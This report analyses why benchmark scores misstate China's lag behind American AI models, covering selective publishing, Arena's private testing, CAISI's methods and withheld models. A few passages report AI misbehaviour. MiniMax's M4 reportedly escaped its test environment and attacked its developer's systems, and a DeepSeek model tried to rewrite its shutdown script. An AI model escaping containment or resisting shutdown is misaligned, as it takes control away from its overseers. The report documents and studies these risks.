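A developer can also prepare a model for a test without using its questions. Much of the training of reasoning models consists of tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems and programming exercises. Benchmark writers also like tasks that a computer can check, so a model can improve faster at benchmark tasks than at ordinary work. *How far behind are open models* suggests that this happens even when developers don't intend it, and that it also inflates scores on private benchmarks, though less. The model's skill at these tasks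 is real, but it doesn't show how well the model does other work.

This kind of preparation is common everywhere, but Chinese developers may do more of it. The newsletter article *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) judges that Chinese open-weight developers concentrate "slightly more on benchmark scores" than comparable American companies. They need to be seen keeping up with the frontier to raise money and win users, while the large American companies have more paying customers whose daily work reveals where a model fails. The article adds that closed models have so far been more robust than open ones with similar scores. This is an experienced observer's impression, not a measurement, but V4-Pro's results on PortBench are consistent with it.

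### Choosing which results to publish

CAISI's nine results for V4-Pro show that choosing which tests to publish can distort a comparison, even without contamination or false figures. V4-Pro leads Opus 4.6 by an average of about two points on the five tests where it did best against that model, and trails by 13 on the other four. A company that published only the first five results would give a misleading impression of V4-Pro.

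DeepSeek did not go nearly that far. Its table shows V4-Pro almost 18 points behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge, and 23 points behind on Apex, a set of especially hard mathematics problems. But the table contains no hacking tests and leaves out ARC-AGI-2. CAISI noted that Z.ai, too, published no results on hacking, safeguards, or how well GLM-5.2 resists hijacking. DeepSeek's table also stops at GPT-5.4 because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 one day before V4-Pro, so the table was already missing the strongest American model when it appeared.

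Companies also choose the test settings. For mathematics, DeepSeek instructed V4-Pro to give a rigorous proof along with the answer, to draw out longer reasoning. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in mathematics, it used wording that Z.ai recommended, and found that scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. That is larger than most differences between leading models on those tests.

American companies select their results in the same way, so comparing two companies' announcements does not necessarily favour China. Readers misjudge the gap when they measure it from only one side's table. They have often used the Chinese side's, because a new Chinese model attracts attention by scoring close to a known American one.

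### Testing many versions and listing one

Visitors write the questions on Arena, the voting site, so nobody can memorise them in advance. A developer can still improve its position by entering many versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of the site's contests, involving 243 models. It found that some companies could test several versions under made-up names, see the ratings, and publish only the version they preferred. Meta had 27 such versions on the site in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Google had ten in the first three months of 2025.

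The advantage comes partly from luck. A model's measured rating is its true rating plus some random error from the votes, and the highest of several measurements is likely to be one with a fortunate error. If the error has a standard deviation of *s* points, a company that enters identical copies and keeps the best can expect to gain about

- 0.6 *s* from two copies,
- 1.5 *s* from ten,
- 2.0 *s* from 27.

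Singh and colleagues tried this by entering the same model twice. The copies received 1,052 and 1,069 points, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If these are the usual 95 per cent margins, *s* is about ten, and the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 20 points from luck alone.

Arena replied that the two ratings agreed within their margins of error. This is true but doesn't answer the criticism, because the strategy exploits that error. Its stronger answer was that the error shrinks as votes accumulate. It calculated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each gains about 11 points, and that this gain disappears as new votes come in after release.

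Versions of a model also differ in quality, so a company that picks the best can gain more than luck alone would give it. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. They also simulated the effect, but their figures are inconsistent. One passage of the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and another gives about 50 from 20. Arena fairly objected that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much variation the researchers assumed. It also argued that a good benchmark should help a company find its best model.

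Willison was disappointed that an early reply from Arena did not address incentives. A company that can withhold its low scores has a strong incentive to keep entering versions until one does well. The winning version may also be better only at pleasing Arena's voters. In April 2025, the version of Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick on Arena differed from the one the public could download. Arena said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena released more than 2,000 of the contests for inspection, added the public version and tightened its rules.

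Companies can also train on the data they get from Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from its contests, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. In an experiment, they found that a model trained without Arena data won 23.5 per cent of its comparisons on a related test, ArenaHard, while one trained on a mixture containing 70 per cent Arena data won 49.9 per cent. The Arena data led to little improvement on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI model as judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena, and they disclosed this.

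The site has since changed some of its practices. The site, then called LMArena, first promised to mark a rating as provisional if a company had tested more than ten versions at once. Under the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, any model a company has tested anonymously keeps a preliminary rating until it receives enough new votes after its release. A company that lists a model before release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same version. Arena also publishes a list of retired models. But companies may still test several versions, and the site still gives the results of anonymous tests only to the developer. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score and suggested a limit of three versions at a time.

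Singh and colleagues name only American companies as the main beneficiaries of private testing. In early 2025, the practice would therefore have made the American lead on Arena look larger than it was, the opposite of contamination's effect. Arena says any developer can use private testing, so Chinese companies may have used it since. The site estimates that the advantage could be worth 11 points before new votes come in, more than a quarter of the 39-point American lead in March 2026.

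### The case against CAISI's figures

CAISI's results make DeepSeek's look selective, but CAISI is hardly neutral. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI abroad. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the Trump administration had ordered the 2025 DeepSeek comparison, which Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented as a contest with an adversary. An office in that position could report a long lag for Chinese models without falsifying anything if it chose tests on which they do badly.

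Outsiders also cannot check the results that matter most. V4-Pro trails Opus 4.6 by an average of 1.4 points on the seven public tests in the table above, and by 16.5 on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The public average understates the difference somewhat, because both models score close to full marks in mathematics, but CAISI's estimate depends heavily on two tests whose questions nobody else can read. Hartford made the same complaint about the private benchmarks of 2025, and it applies more strongly to the 2026 evaluation. The third large deficit is uncertain because CAISI estimated V4-Pro's score of 32 per cent from only some of the 285 hacking exercises.

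CAISI's test settings may also have lowered V4-Pro's scores. CAISI ran every model with the same standard agent software and limited how much text each could process, while DeepSeek used its own software and allowed up to 500 steps. Their results on SWE-Bench Verified give a rough idea of the effect. V4-Pro scored 80.6 per cent in DeepSeek's table and 74 in CAISI's, whereas Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 and 79. CAISI acknowledges that it tends to get lower scores on this benchmark than other testers. On CAISI's rating scale, V4-Pro's drop is worth about 66 points and Opus 4.6's about 19. If V4-Pro were at the same relative disadvantage on every test, correcting for it would add 46 points to its rating, or a little under a month of American progress.

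For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested three of the American models with some safeguards switched off so that refusals would not lower their scores. That is the right choice for measuring the most a model can do, but the public could only use the versions with those safeguards on. The gap between the publicly available models was smaller than the gap CAISI measured, especially for hacking.

CAISI responds to the charge of picking its tests mainly by saying that it fixed the set in advance, but its report cites no dated record of that decision, so readers have to trust it. The commitment also covers only one evaluation at a time. Of the nine tests in the V4-Pro report, only four had appeared in the Kimi K2 Thinking report five months earlier, and ARC-AGI-2 was gone again by July. Replacing tests that have become too easy is reasonable, but each replacement gives CAISI another chance to pick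 its tests. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, NIST had to estimate hacking ability from a single test of 41 tasks, and it widened the margin of error to account for this.

CAISI's check on GPQA-Diamond, and its mathematics check for GLM-5.2, show that it installed the models properly. They are weaker evidence about PortBench, where a model works through many steps with software tools and unfamiliar software could cause errors that a science quiz would not reveal. CAISI runs the weights on its own servers, so it at least avoids the badly configured outside hosts that may have distorted other private tests.

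The best evidence of CAISI's good faith is that it published findings that did not suit its minister. It reported that V4-Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American competitor, on five of seven benchmarks. It also used Z.ai's recommended instruction, which raised GLM-5.2's scores, and described that model as probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models. The British institute's tests support CAISI's estimates, since both offices put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking. Britain is an American ally, but it has no leading developer of its own to promote against DeepSeek. Epoch AI independently rated V4-Pro about level with GPT-5, as CAISI did. Taken together, this evidence makes a large political bias unlikely.

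### How much to allow for

A lag inferred from a Chinese developer's own table is probably three to five months too short. V4-Pro's published scores implied a lag of two months, while CAISI measured eight. Z.ai's claim for GLM-5.2 implied no more than two months, while CAISI measured six. The correction is smaller than these differences because CAISI's settings, its private tests and its decision to switch off American safeguards could together have lengthened its estimates by a month or two.

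Public benchmarks are more reliable when someone other than the developer runs them, but they still understate China's lag. *How far behind are open models* found a difference of about four months between public and private results. Some of that difference comes from faults in the private tests, so adding two to four months to a lag based on public tests seems about right. Epoch AI's index needs less correction, since it includes some private tests and its result for V4-Pro matched CAISI's. The bigger problem with the index is its generous rule for ties, which can take two months off the lag.

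In December 2026, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models. If that figure comes from an index based mainly on public tests, the real lag was probably two to four months longer, or five to seven months in total. But this correction is based on models released in the first half of the year, and the British results suggest that Chinese models have also been improving on unfamiliar tests, so it may already be too large.

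Private testing on Arena has probably favoured American companies, so it is sensible to allow about ten points for this when reading a newly listed model's score. The subject tested matters more than any average score. If a Chinese model matches an American one in contest mathematics, the two are very likely equally good at it. But that result is poor evidence about their ability in hacking or long programming jobs, where V4-Pro scored 14 to 16 points below an American model that it had beaten on all three mathematics tests.

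## What the public record leaves out on each side

Adjusting for inflated scores helps only with models that somebody outside the company has tested. A leaderboard can rank a model only if the leaderboard's operators can send it questions or the developer publishes scores. Epoch AI's index, for example, has no entry for a model that only its developer's staff can use, or for one that an army runs on its own network.

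American companies appear to hold back more of their best work than Chinese companies do. American testers can also examine Chinese models far more closely than Chinese testers can examine American ones, at least while Chinese companies keep publishing their models' weights.

### Strong models held back in 2026

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. According to scaling01's post, the company's staff could use a version of it from 24 February 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic gave a small group of technology and security firms access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable tool. On 9 June, it released a different model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. The blogger thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model trained from Mythos Preview, with extra safety training.

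Developers sometimes disclose a model's capabilities while withholding the model itself. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for Mythos, and disclosed its leap in hacking ability, before releasing it. CAISI also tested Mythos, and its July report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 gives the following scores, in per cent. The middle column shows the better of two American models on general sale, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

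| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best of two public US models | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 79.5 | 83.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

Mythos Preview, a restricted model, stood out only on ExploitBench, which gives a model known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. It scored 16 points above the better public model on that test, and within five points of it, sometimes below, on all the others. Including Mythos Preview nearly doubles the gap between American and Chinese scores on ExploitBench, from 19 points to 36, but widens it by less than four points on any other test. A reader who knew only the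 public models would therefore have had a fair idea of American ability in general but underestimated American ability to build attacks.

The public record contains less about OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it because it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its operators intend. The decision was unrelated to capability scores, and outsiders never got to measure the model. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November.

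Other unreleased models have become known through published results. The news site The Record reported that on 30 November Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Two days later, according to Radar Digital, Google DeepMind posted number theory results from a team of AI agents using an internal version of Gemini 4. Mathematicians anywhere, including in China, can check such proofs. A proof is strong evidence that a model can do at least one very hard thing, but it doesn't show how the model would do on ordinary work, how many problems it failed to solve, or what the computing cost.

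### How far ahead the unreleased models are

The few available estimates compare the date a company's staff had a model with the date the public got it or something like it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). OpenAI announced o3 about four months before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, three and a half months before the public got Fable 5 on 9 June. In July, scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score 161 on Epoch AI's index, one point above Fable 5's score at the time, so the public model was about as capable overall.

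That estimate is shaky. The blogger had to convert it from Anthropic's own version of the index, and the 90 per cent range runs from 158 to 166. The starting date is also uncertain. Epoch AI distinguishes two versions of Mythos Preview, an early one from an internal checkpoint (a state of the model saved during development) and a much stronger one from April. If the staff had only the early version in February, their head start was closer to two months.

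Epoch AI also found that, on an index made up only of hacking tests, the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The seven-month figure means that someone extending the earlier trend would have expected a model this good at hacking around November 2026. It does not mean that Anthropic had a seven-month internal lead.

The same July post argues that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models, partly because they did not know how the law would treat models with dangerous hacking or weapons skills. It assumes that two such models, GPT-6 and Fable 5.1, had already finished training. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that by mid-November Alibaba was comparing its new model with Fable 5.1. The timing is consistent with the argument but does not prove it, since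 four months is long enough to finish a model that was not ready in July.

These delays change the time lag between the countries less directly than one might expect. Lags count back to the date when American models passed China's present level, and a still stronger unreleased model does not move that date. What matters is how long each side keeps a finished model before releasing it. If American companies wait *a* months and Chinese companies wait *c* months, then

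lag between finished models = lag between released models + *a* − *c*

Kimi K3, for example, was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind by release dates. If American companies typically waited three and a half months to release a finished model and Moonshot did not wait at all, the lag between finished models was eight or nine months. The blogger suggests adding only about a month, because American companies do more thorough safety testing. Adding one to three months seems reasonable for mid-2026, because every developer needs some time to prepare a release and *c* therefore cannot be zero.

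The allowance may have to grow, because companies may keep their most capable models in-house. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 people gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research. Half expected companies to keep them in-house, and a fifth expected public release. A company that keeps such a model to itself can use it to speed up its own work. On the other hand, companies need revenue, insiders leak, and the industry often boasts. A company could also sell a weaker version and keep the full one, in which case the leaderboards would show only the weaker model.

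### What Chinese companies hold back

No comparable set of dates seems to be public for Chinese models. In one early case, DeepSeek used an R1-series model to train V3, which it released 25 days before R1, so *c* was at least that long for some version of R1.

Chinese companies may have kept less in reserve. Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China "apparently shares its best with everyone", and that startups need the attention to attract money and staff. Chinese companies are also short of advanced chips, which makes it hard to serve customers and train the next model at once, and leaves little computing for a model that only employees use. But this is an inference from incentives, so it can't rule out a secret model.

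The incentives are also changing. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, describes M4, a new model from the startup MiniMax. The company restricted some of M4's capabilities in the public version and plans to offer them separately to a limited number of approved research institutions in China. MiniMax says M4 broke published encryption schemes with no known previous breaks, found serious unknown flaws in widely used open-source software, and combined several flaws to escape its test environment and attack the company's own systems.

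This is close to what Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Foreign governments learned of the capability from the company's description, but they can measure only the restricted version. They also have to rely on MiniMax's own claims for the rest, and a startup competing for customers has some reason to make its model sound powerful.

Other Chinese companies have weakened their models before release. Alibaba excluded data meant to improve attack skills from Qwen4-Max's training, according to Stan. Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81. A careful tester would correctly measure the released model at 81 per cent, but a government judging what China's armed forces could obtain from Moonshot would do better to start from 90.

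### Unequal access for testers

Because GLM-5.2 has open weights, CAISI was able to download the model and test it on its own servers. Z.ai could not see the questions, change the model during the test or tell that a test was under way. CAISI could therefore use PortBench without risk that the tasks would reach a Chinese developer.

American companies helped CAISI in a different way, by letting it test their models' capabilities through online services without the separate filters that normally monitor a model's traffic and block dangerous requests. The American and Chinese models all kept the refusals they had learned in training. Customers cannot buy access without these filters, and most could not buy Mythos Preview at all.

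A Chinese government laboratory has none of these advantages. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they are based. The US government can restrict access further. According to *中国大模型的集体隐形出海* (王, 2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two strongest models. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff abroad. The company could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it took both models offline worldwide.

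The department lifted the order after 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to cooperate with government reviews of its new models, and the department kept the power to cut off access again. The order came three days after Fable 5 went on sale, so trackers everywhere, including American ones, lost access to the strongest public model for most of its first month.

The regional bans do not stop Chinese developers from comparing their models with American ones. DeepSeek's report on V4-Pro includes scores for GPT-5.4, and Moonshot published a comparison on 35 benchmarks in which Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and Fable 5 on 12. Some of these figures may come from the American companies' own announcements. But a new DeepSeek policy, described below, requires the company to compare each of its models with leading closed ones through their services, so DeepSeek evidently expects some kind of access.

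Chinese evaluators outside the companies have published results on American models too. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from July 2025, tested American and Chinese models for dangers such as hacking, help with biological weapons and deception. It found that no model had crossed its red lines, though some had reached its warning level. Concordia AI's online platform monitors the same kinds of risk in leading models from both countries. SuperCLUE, a leaderboard of Chinese-language tasks, also ranks American models.

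Chinese testers all have to use the versions that American companies sell, with the filters on. These filters can greatly change the results. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) describes a November 2026 test by Concordia AI in which, without the provider's filters, a DeepSeek model tried 40 per cent of the time to rewrite the script that would shut it down. With the filters, it tried 12 per cent of the time. Filters can also hide an American model's hacking skills from a Chinese official who tests it, because a blocked request looks much like a failure. Beijing is therefore likely to underestimate American models on dangerous tasks, where a mistake matters most to its security, unless it also reads the results that CAISI and the companies publish.

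### How long China's weights will stay public

Washington's advantage depends on decisions by a handful of Chinese companies, and in November 2026 two of them made different choices about publishing weights. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 12 days after releasing the model. On 16 November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, only as a service.

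Alibaba had opened the weights of a Max model only once before Qwen4-Max, with Qwen3.8-Max in August, according to a post on a Korean programmers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Keeping Qwen4-Max closed was therefore a return to the company's usual practice for its largest model, although Stan presented it as a break with earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba still plans to open the smaller Qwen4 models. Qwen4-Max was also not clearly China's best model. It came first on four of the 16 benchmarks that Alibaba published, and on Terminal-Bench 4.0 it scored 48.5 per cent, against 67.2 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1.

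DeepSeek's new policy, published on 3 December, may matter more because it sets out in advance when the company will withhold model weights. The policy assigns each unreleased model one of three tiers for each of four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The table combines the accounts in ChinaTechNews and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

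| Tier | How the model compares in a given area of risk | When DeepSeek may release the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | After the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | After further risk analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Only if the analysis also finds a sufficient safety margin |

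DeepSeek judges separately whether to offer a model online and whether to release its weights, so it may sell access to a model without making it downloadable. Before releasing any weights, it will test the model without its online filters, since the download does not include them.

If a DeepSeek model matched the best American ones at hacking, it would fall into L3 under the policy. DeepSeek is therefore most likely to withhold the release that would best show foreign governments that China had caught up. The policy does add to the public record, because the documentation of each new model will have to state which risks DeepSeek evaluated and why it chose to publish. But the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed thresholds, and has not committed to publishing the full analysis for L3 models.

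Financial incentives could also lead Chinese developers to close their models. Dina (2026) reported in July, in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*, that the bank Goldman Sachs thought Chinese developers might charge cloud companies for hosting their open-weight models. Such a fee would barely affect testing as long as the weights could still be downloaded. A developer that made most of its money from its own online service would have a stronger reason to stop releasing weights altogether.

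The Chinese government could also restrict open releases. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported policy analysts' warnings that the rules might soon change. Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a speech in Shanghai that month, and some observers took this as a final decision in its favour. Webster disagrees because the speech also called for security and control, and because Chinese officials had used its phrase about open source since 2017, before today's models existed. Webster thinks Beijing could stop open releases whenever it wished, by law or otherwise, and that it evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 too dangerous to share.

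Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change Beijing's mind about open models, since the authorities already monitor the Chinese internet closely and the best models need hardware worth millions of dollars. He finds it much more plausible that Beijing would act if open models began to threaten Chinese computer systems. As of July, the analysis by American and British testers that Webster cites had not put the leading Chinese models at that level, but M4's results come closer, if MiniMax described them accurately.

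China would stay on the leaderboards even if its developers generally moved to closed models. Public tests and user votes would continue, because anyone can pay to send questions to a closed model such as Qwen4-Max. For private tests, however, CAISI would have to send its secret tasks to Alibaba's servers or leave them out. Chinese models have lagged furthest on these tests, so dropping them from the comparison would make China appear to catch up even if its models had not changed.

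Open weights also make it harder to say which country a capability belongs to. In March 2026, the American company behind Cursor, a popular programming tool, released a model called Composer 2 without saying what it was built on. 王 recounts that within 24 hours a developer found an identifier in the service's logs that pointed to Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Epoch AI's data lists each model under the country of the organisation that released it. This rule is sensible, but it would count a model like Composer 2 as American.

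### State and military systems

Most public knowledge of military AI use comes from contracts and purchasing notices. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That October, Reuters reported that about a dozen Chinese military tenders that year had mentioned DeepSeek, and that the arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used a DeepSeek model. Such documents show that a military wants a model, and sometimes which one. They rarely show whether the system works, what secret data the military has trained it on, or which weapons and sensors it connects to.

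A Chinese military institute can download the open weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, train the model further on its own material and run it on a network with no link to the internet. Foreign testers can examine the original model but not the retrained version. On the American side, outsiders similarly cannot see the classified hacking benchmark that the government set up in June 2026.

Even a perfect general score would be a poor guide to military strength, because so much depends on the rest of the system. The American army, for example, uses Maven, software that combines images and other intelligence to help find targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, reported that an army corps using Maven in exercises had matched the work of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of some 2,000. The gain came from years of connecting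 data and training soldiers, and owed little to the kind of model that leaderboards rank. An army with good data and a model six months behind the frontier could easily outperform one with a better model but no access to its own sensors.

An average can also hide a difference in a specific skill that matters a great deal. GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview both scored above 95 per cent on two of CAISI's three mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 was ahead on the third, but they were 36 points apart on ExploitBench. For a government worried about attacks on its power grid, that last comparison is more useful than any combined index, though it does not show whether the other side has put such a model to use.

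### What the law makes companies disclose

Some of the missing information reaches officials, because several governments require AI companies to report on their models. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new model. They must also assess the risks of using their models internally and send the state's emergency office a summary, normally every three months. Beijing can read the published documents but cannot get the summaries through a public records request, because the law exempts them.

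The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of its most capable models, covering how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop other models. The AI Office has to protect trade secrets, and the code asks companies to publish only summaries, and only when these are needed to deal with a serious risk. Charnock and colleagues note that neither the code nor SB 53 specifies what information about internal use a company should disclose or make public.

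Webster describes China's rules as unusually well developed for AI services that run inside the country, especially on censorship and monitoring. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Officials learn about the training data and check how the service answers sensitive questions. The regulator publishes lists of registered services and the companies behind them, but no capability scores. The measures do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so even the Chinese government learns little from them about what its own companies have not released.

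Western regulators have trouble overseeing internal models too. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a company can describe a system its staff use every day as research, which the rules often exempt. Officials also can't demand information about an internal system unless they know it exists, and only the company can tell them that.

Charnock and colleagues propose a way to fill part of the gap in public scores. Companies would run major internal models on a few benchmarks relevant to AI research, either at each important update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. They would also report how much of their internal computing went to unreleased models, how long these models worked without human direction, and how their abilities differed from those of the public versions. Regulators or trusted outside reviewers would get the details, and the public would get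 summaries. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the commercial risks to be manageable, but they warn that if a company revealed a large shift of computing towards internal use, its competitors might feel compelled to speed up too, and a rival government that read the figures could react the same way.

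## How governments have used the public record

Since January 2025, American officials have taken Chinese models' test scores sometimes as reassurance and sometimes as a warning. In one case, they did both within a week about the same model. Chinese officials and state newspapers have also quoted public rankings, mainly to argue that China's developers succeed through their own work.

### Washington's response to DeepSeek R1

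President Trump and Howard Lutnick, then his nominee for commerce secretary, both responded to DeepSeek's model in January 2025 without relying on a benchmark. On 27 January, as American technology shares fell, Trump called the model a wake-up call for American industry and added that cheaper AI could be a good thing. Two days later, Lutnick accused DeepSeek of stealing American technology, as The Washington Times (2025) reported.

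Congress worried more about what happened to DeepSeek users' data than about how capable the company's models were. A House bill introduced in February would have banned DeepSeek's app from government devices because users' data could reach the Chinese state. In April the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which accused the company of sending Americans' data to China, copying American models and using restricted chips. These complaints would have been just as serious if R1 had been a mediocre model. Tim Fist addressed performance more directly in his testimony that month, which included an estimate of V3's lag.

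Chip controls did not follow the scores closely either. The Biden administration published a worldwide licensing system for AI chips five days before R1 came out, and the Trump administration dropped it in May. In April, Washington started requiring licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia told investors that the government's stated reason was the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer, though the move had looked like a response to DeepSeek. By July, Nvidia had announced that it expected to resume sales. Washington tightened and then relaxed the rule within about three months, while DeepSeek stayed four or five months behind on Epoch AI's index.

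Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, directed CAISI to study leading Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. CAISI's report on DeepSeek followed in September, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick used its scores to argue against Chinese AI in general. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote that DeepSeek's weaknesses in hacking and software engineering showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A year later, members of Congress also argued against Chinese AI, but on the grounds that its models had become too good.

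Formal bans came slowly. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security ordered DeepSeek's technology off the systems of all federal civilian agencies in October 2026, 21 months after R1's release. The Defense Department had already barred its own agencies and contractors from using it.

### Kimi K3, from release to assessment

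Relations over AI were tense well before Moonshot released Kimi K3. On 23 April 2026 the White House issued a memo accusing China of stealing American AI companies' work on an industrial scale. Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026) noted that the memo could sour a meeting the two presidents had planned for May. Chip shares were also falling. On 7 July the Philadelphia index of chip companies lost 4.65 per cent after Samsung's results disappointed investors, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq sinks as AI worries hit chipmakers* (2026).

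Moonshot released the model on 16 July, at first only as a service. Within hours it led Arena's ranking for front-end coding (the parts of a website or app that users see), ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In Arena's general text ranking it tied with Sol and beat the standard version of Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably the model did real work, and that nobody outside Moonshot could inspect the weights until their planned release on 27 July.

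By Friday the caution had mostly gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said America's commanding lead was over, and contrasted Kimi K3 with CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek. David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, called Kimi K3's first place on the front-end ranking "concerning". He blamed American policy, including bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) noted that Sacks had argued for light regulation for years.

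Investors sold chip shares that morning. The Philadelphia index fell another 3.9 per cent and entered a bear market, usually defined as a drop of a fifth from a recent peak. Leon and Stamm's *US stocks plunge as concerns of ‘DeepSeek 2.0’ hit chipmakers* attributed the sell-off to Kimi K3, but also quoted an analyst who saw a crowded trade unwinding. It reported that worries about AI spending had resurfaced the day before, when the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC published its results. The broader Nasdaq Composite lost 1.4 per cent on Friday, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

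Chinese state media cited the rankings on Monday 20 July. The Global Times editorial *Why have China's large AI models taken the world by storm* (2026) used the first-place result on Arena's front-end ranking as evidence for a "Chinese approach" more open than the West's. China Daily's *Kimi K3 gets high evaluation scores* (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis had given the model 57 points on its Intelligence Index, third in the world.

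On Wednesday 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, made the American government's most serious accusation, writing that the White House had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. He added that the company had built a system for switching between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. Hours later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese companies that did this and add them to the Entity List, a US blacklist that restricts trade with listed companies.

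The British and American testing institutes published their results the next day. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model "significantly below" the leading American models at hacking. The table shows the main figures. The American average on ExploitBench comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

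| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks on which the model achieved the most serious result | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in an attack on a simulated company network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Attempts that completed the whole network attack | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

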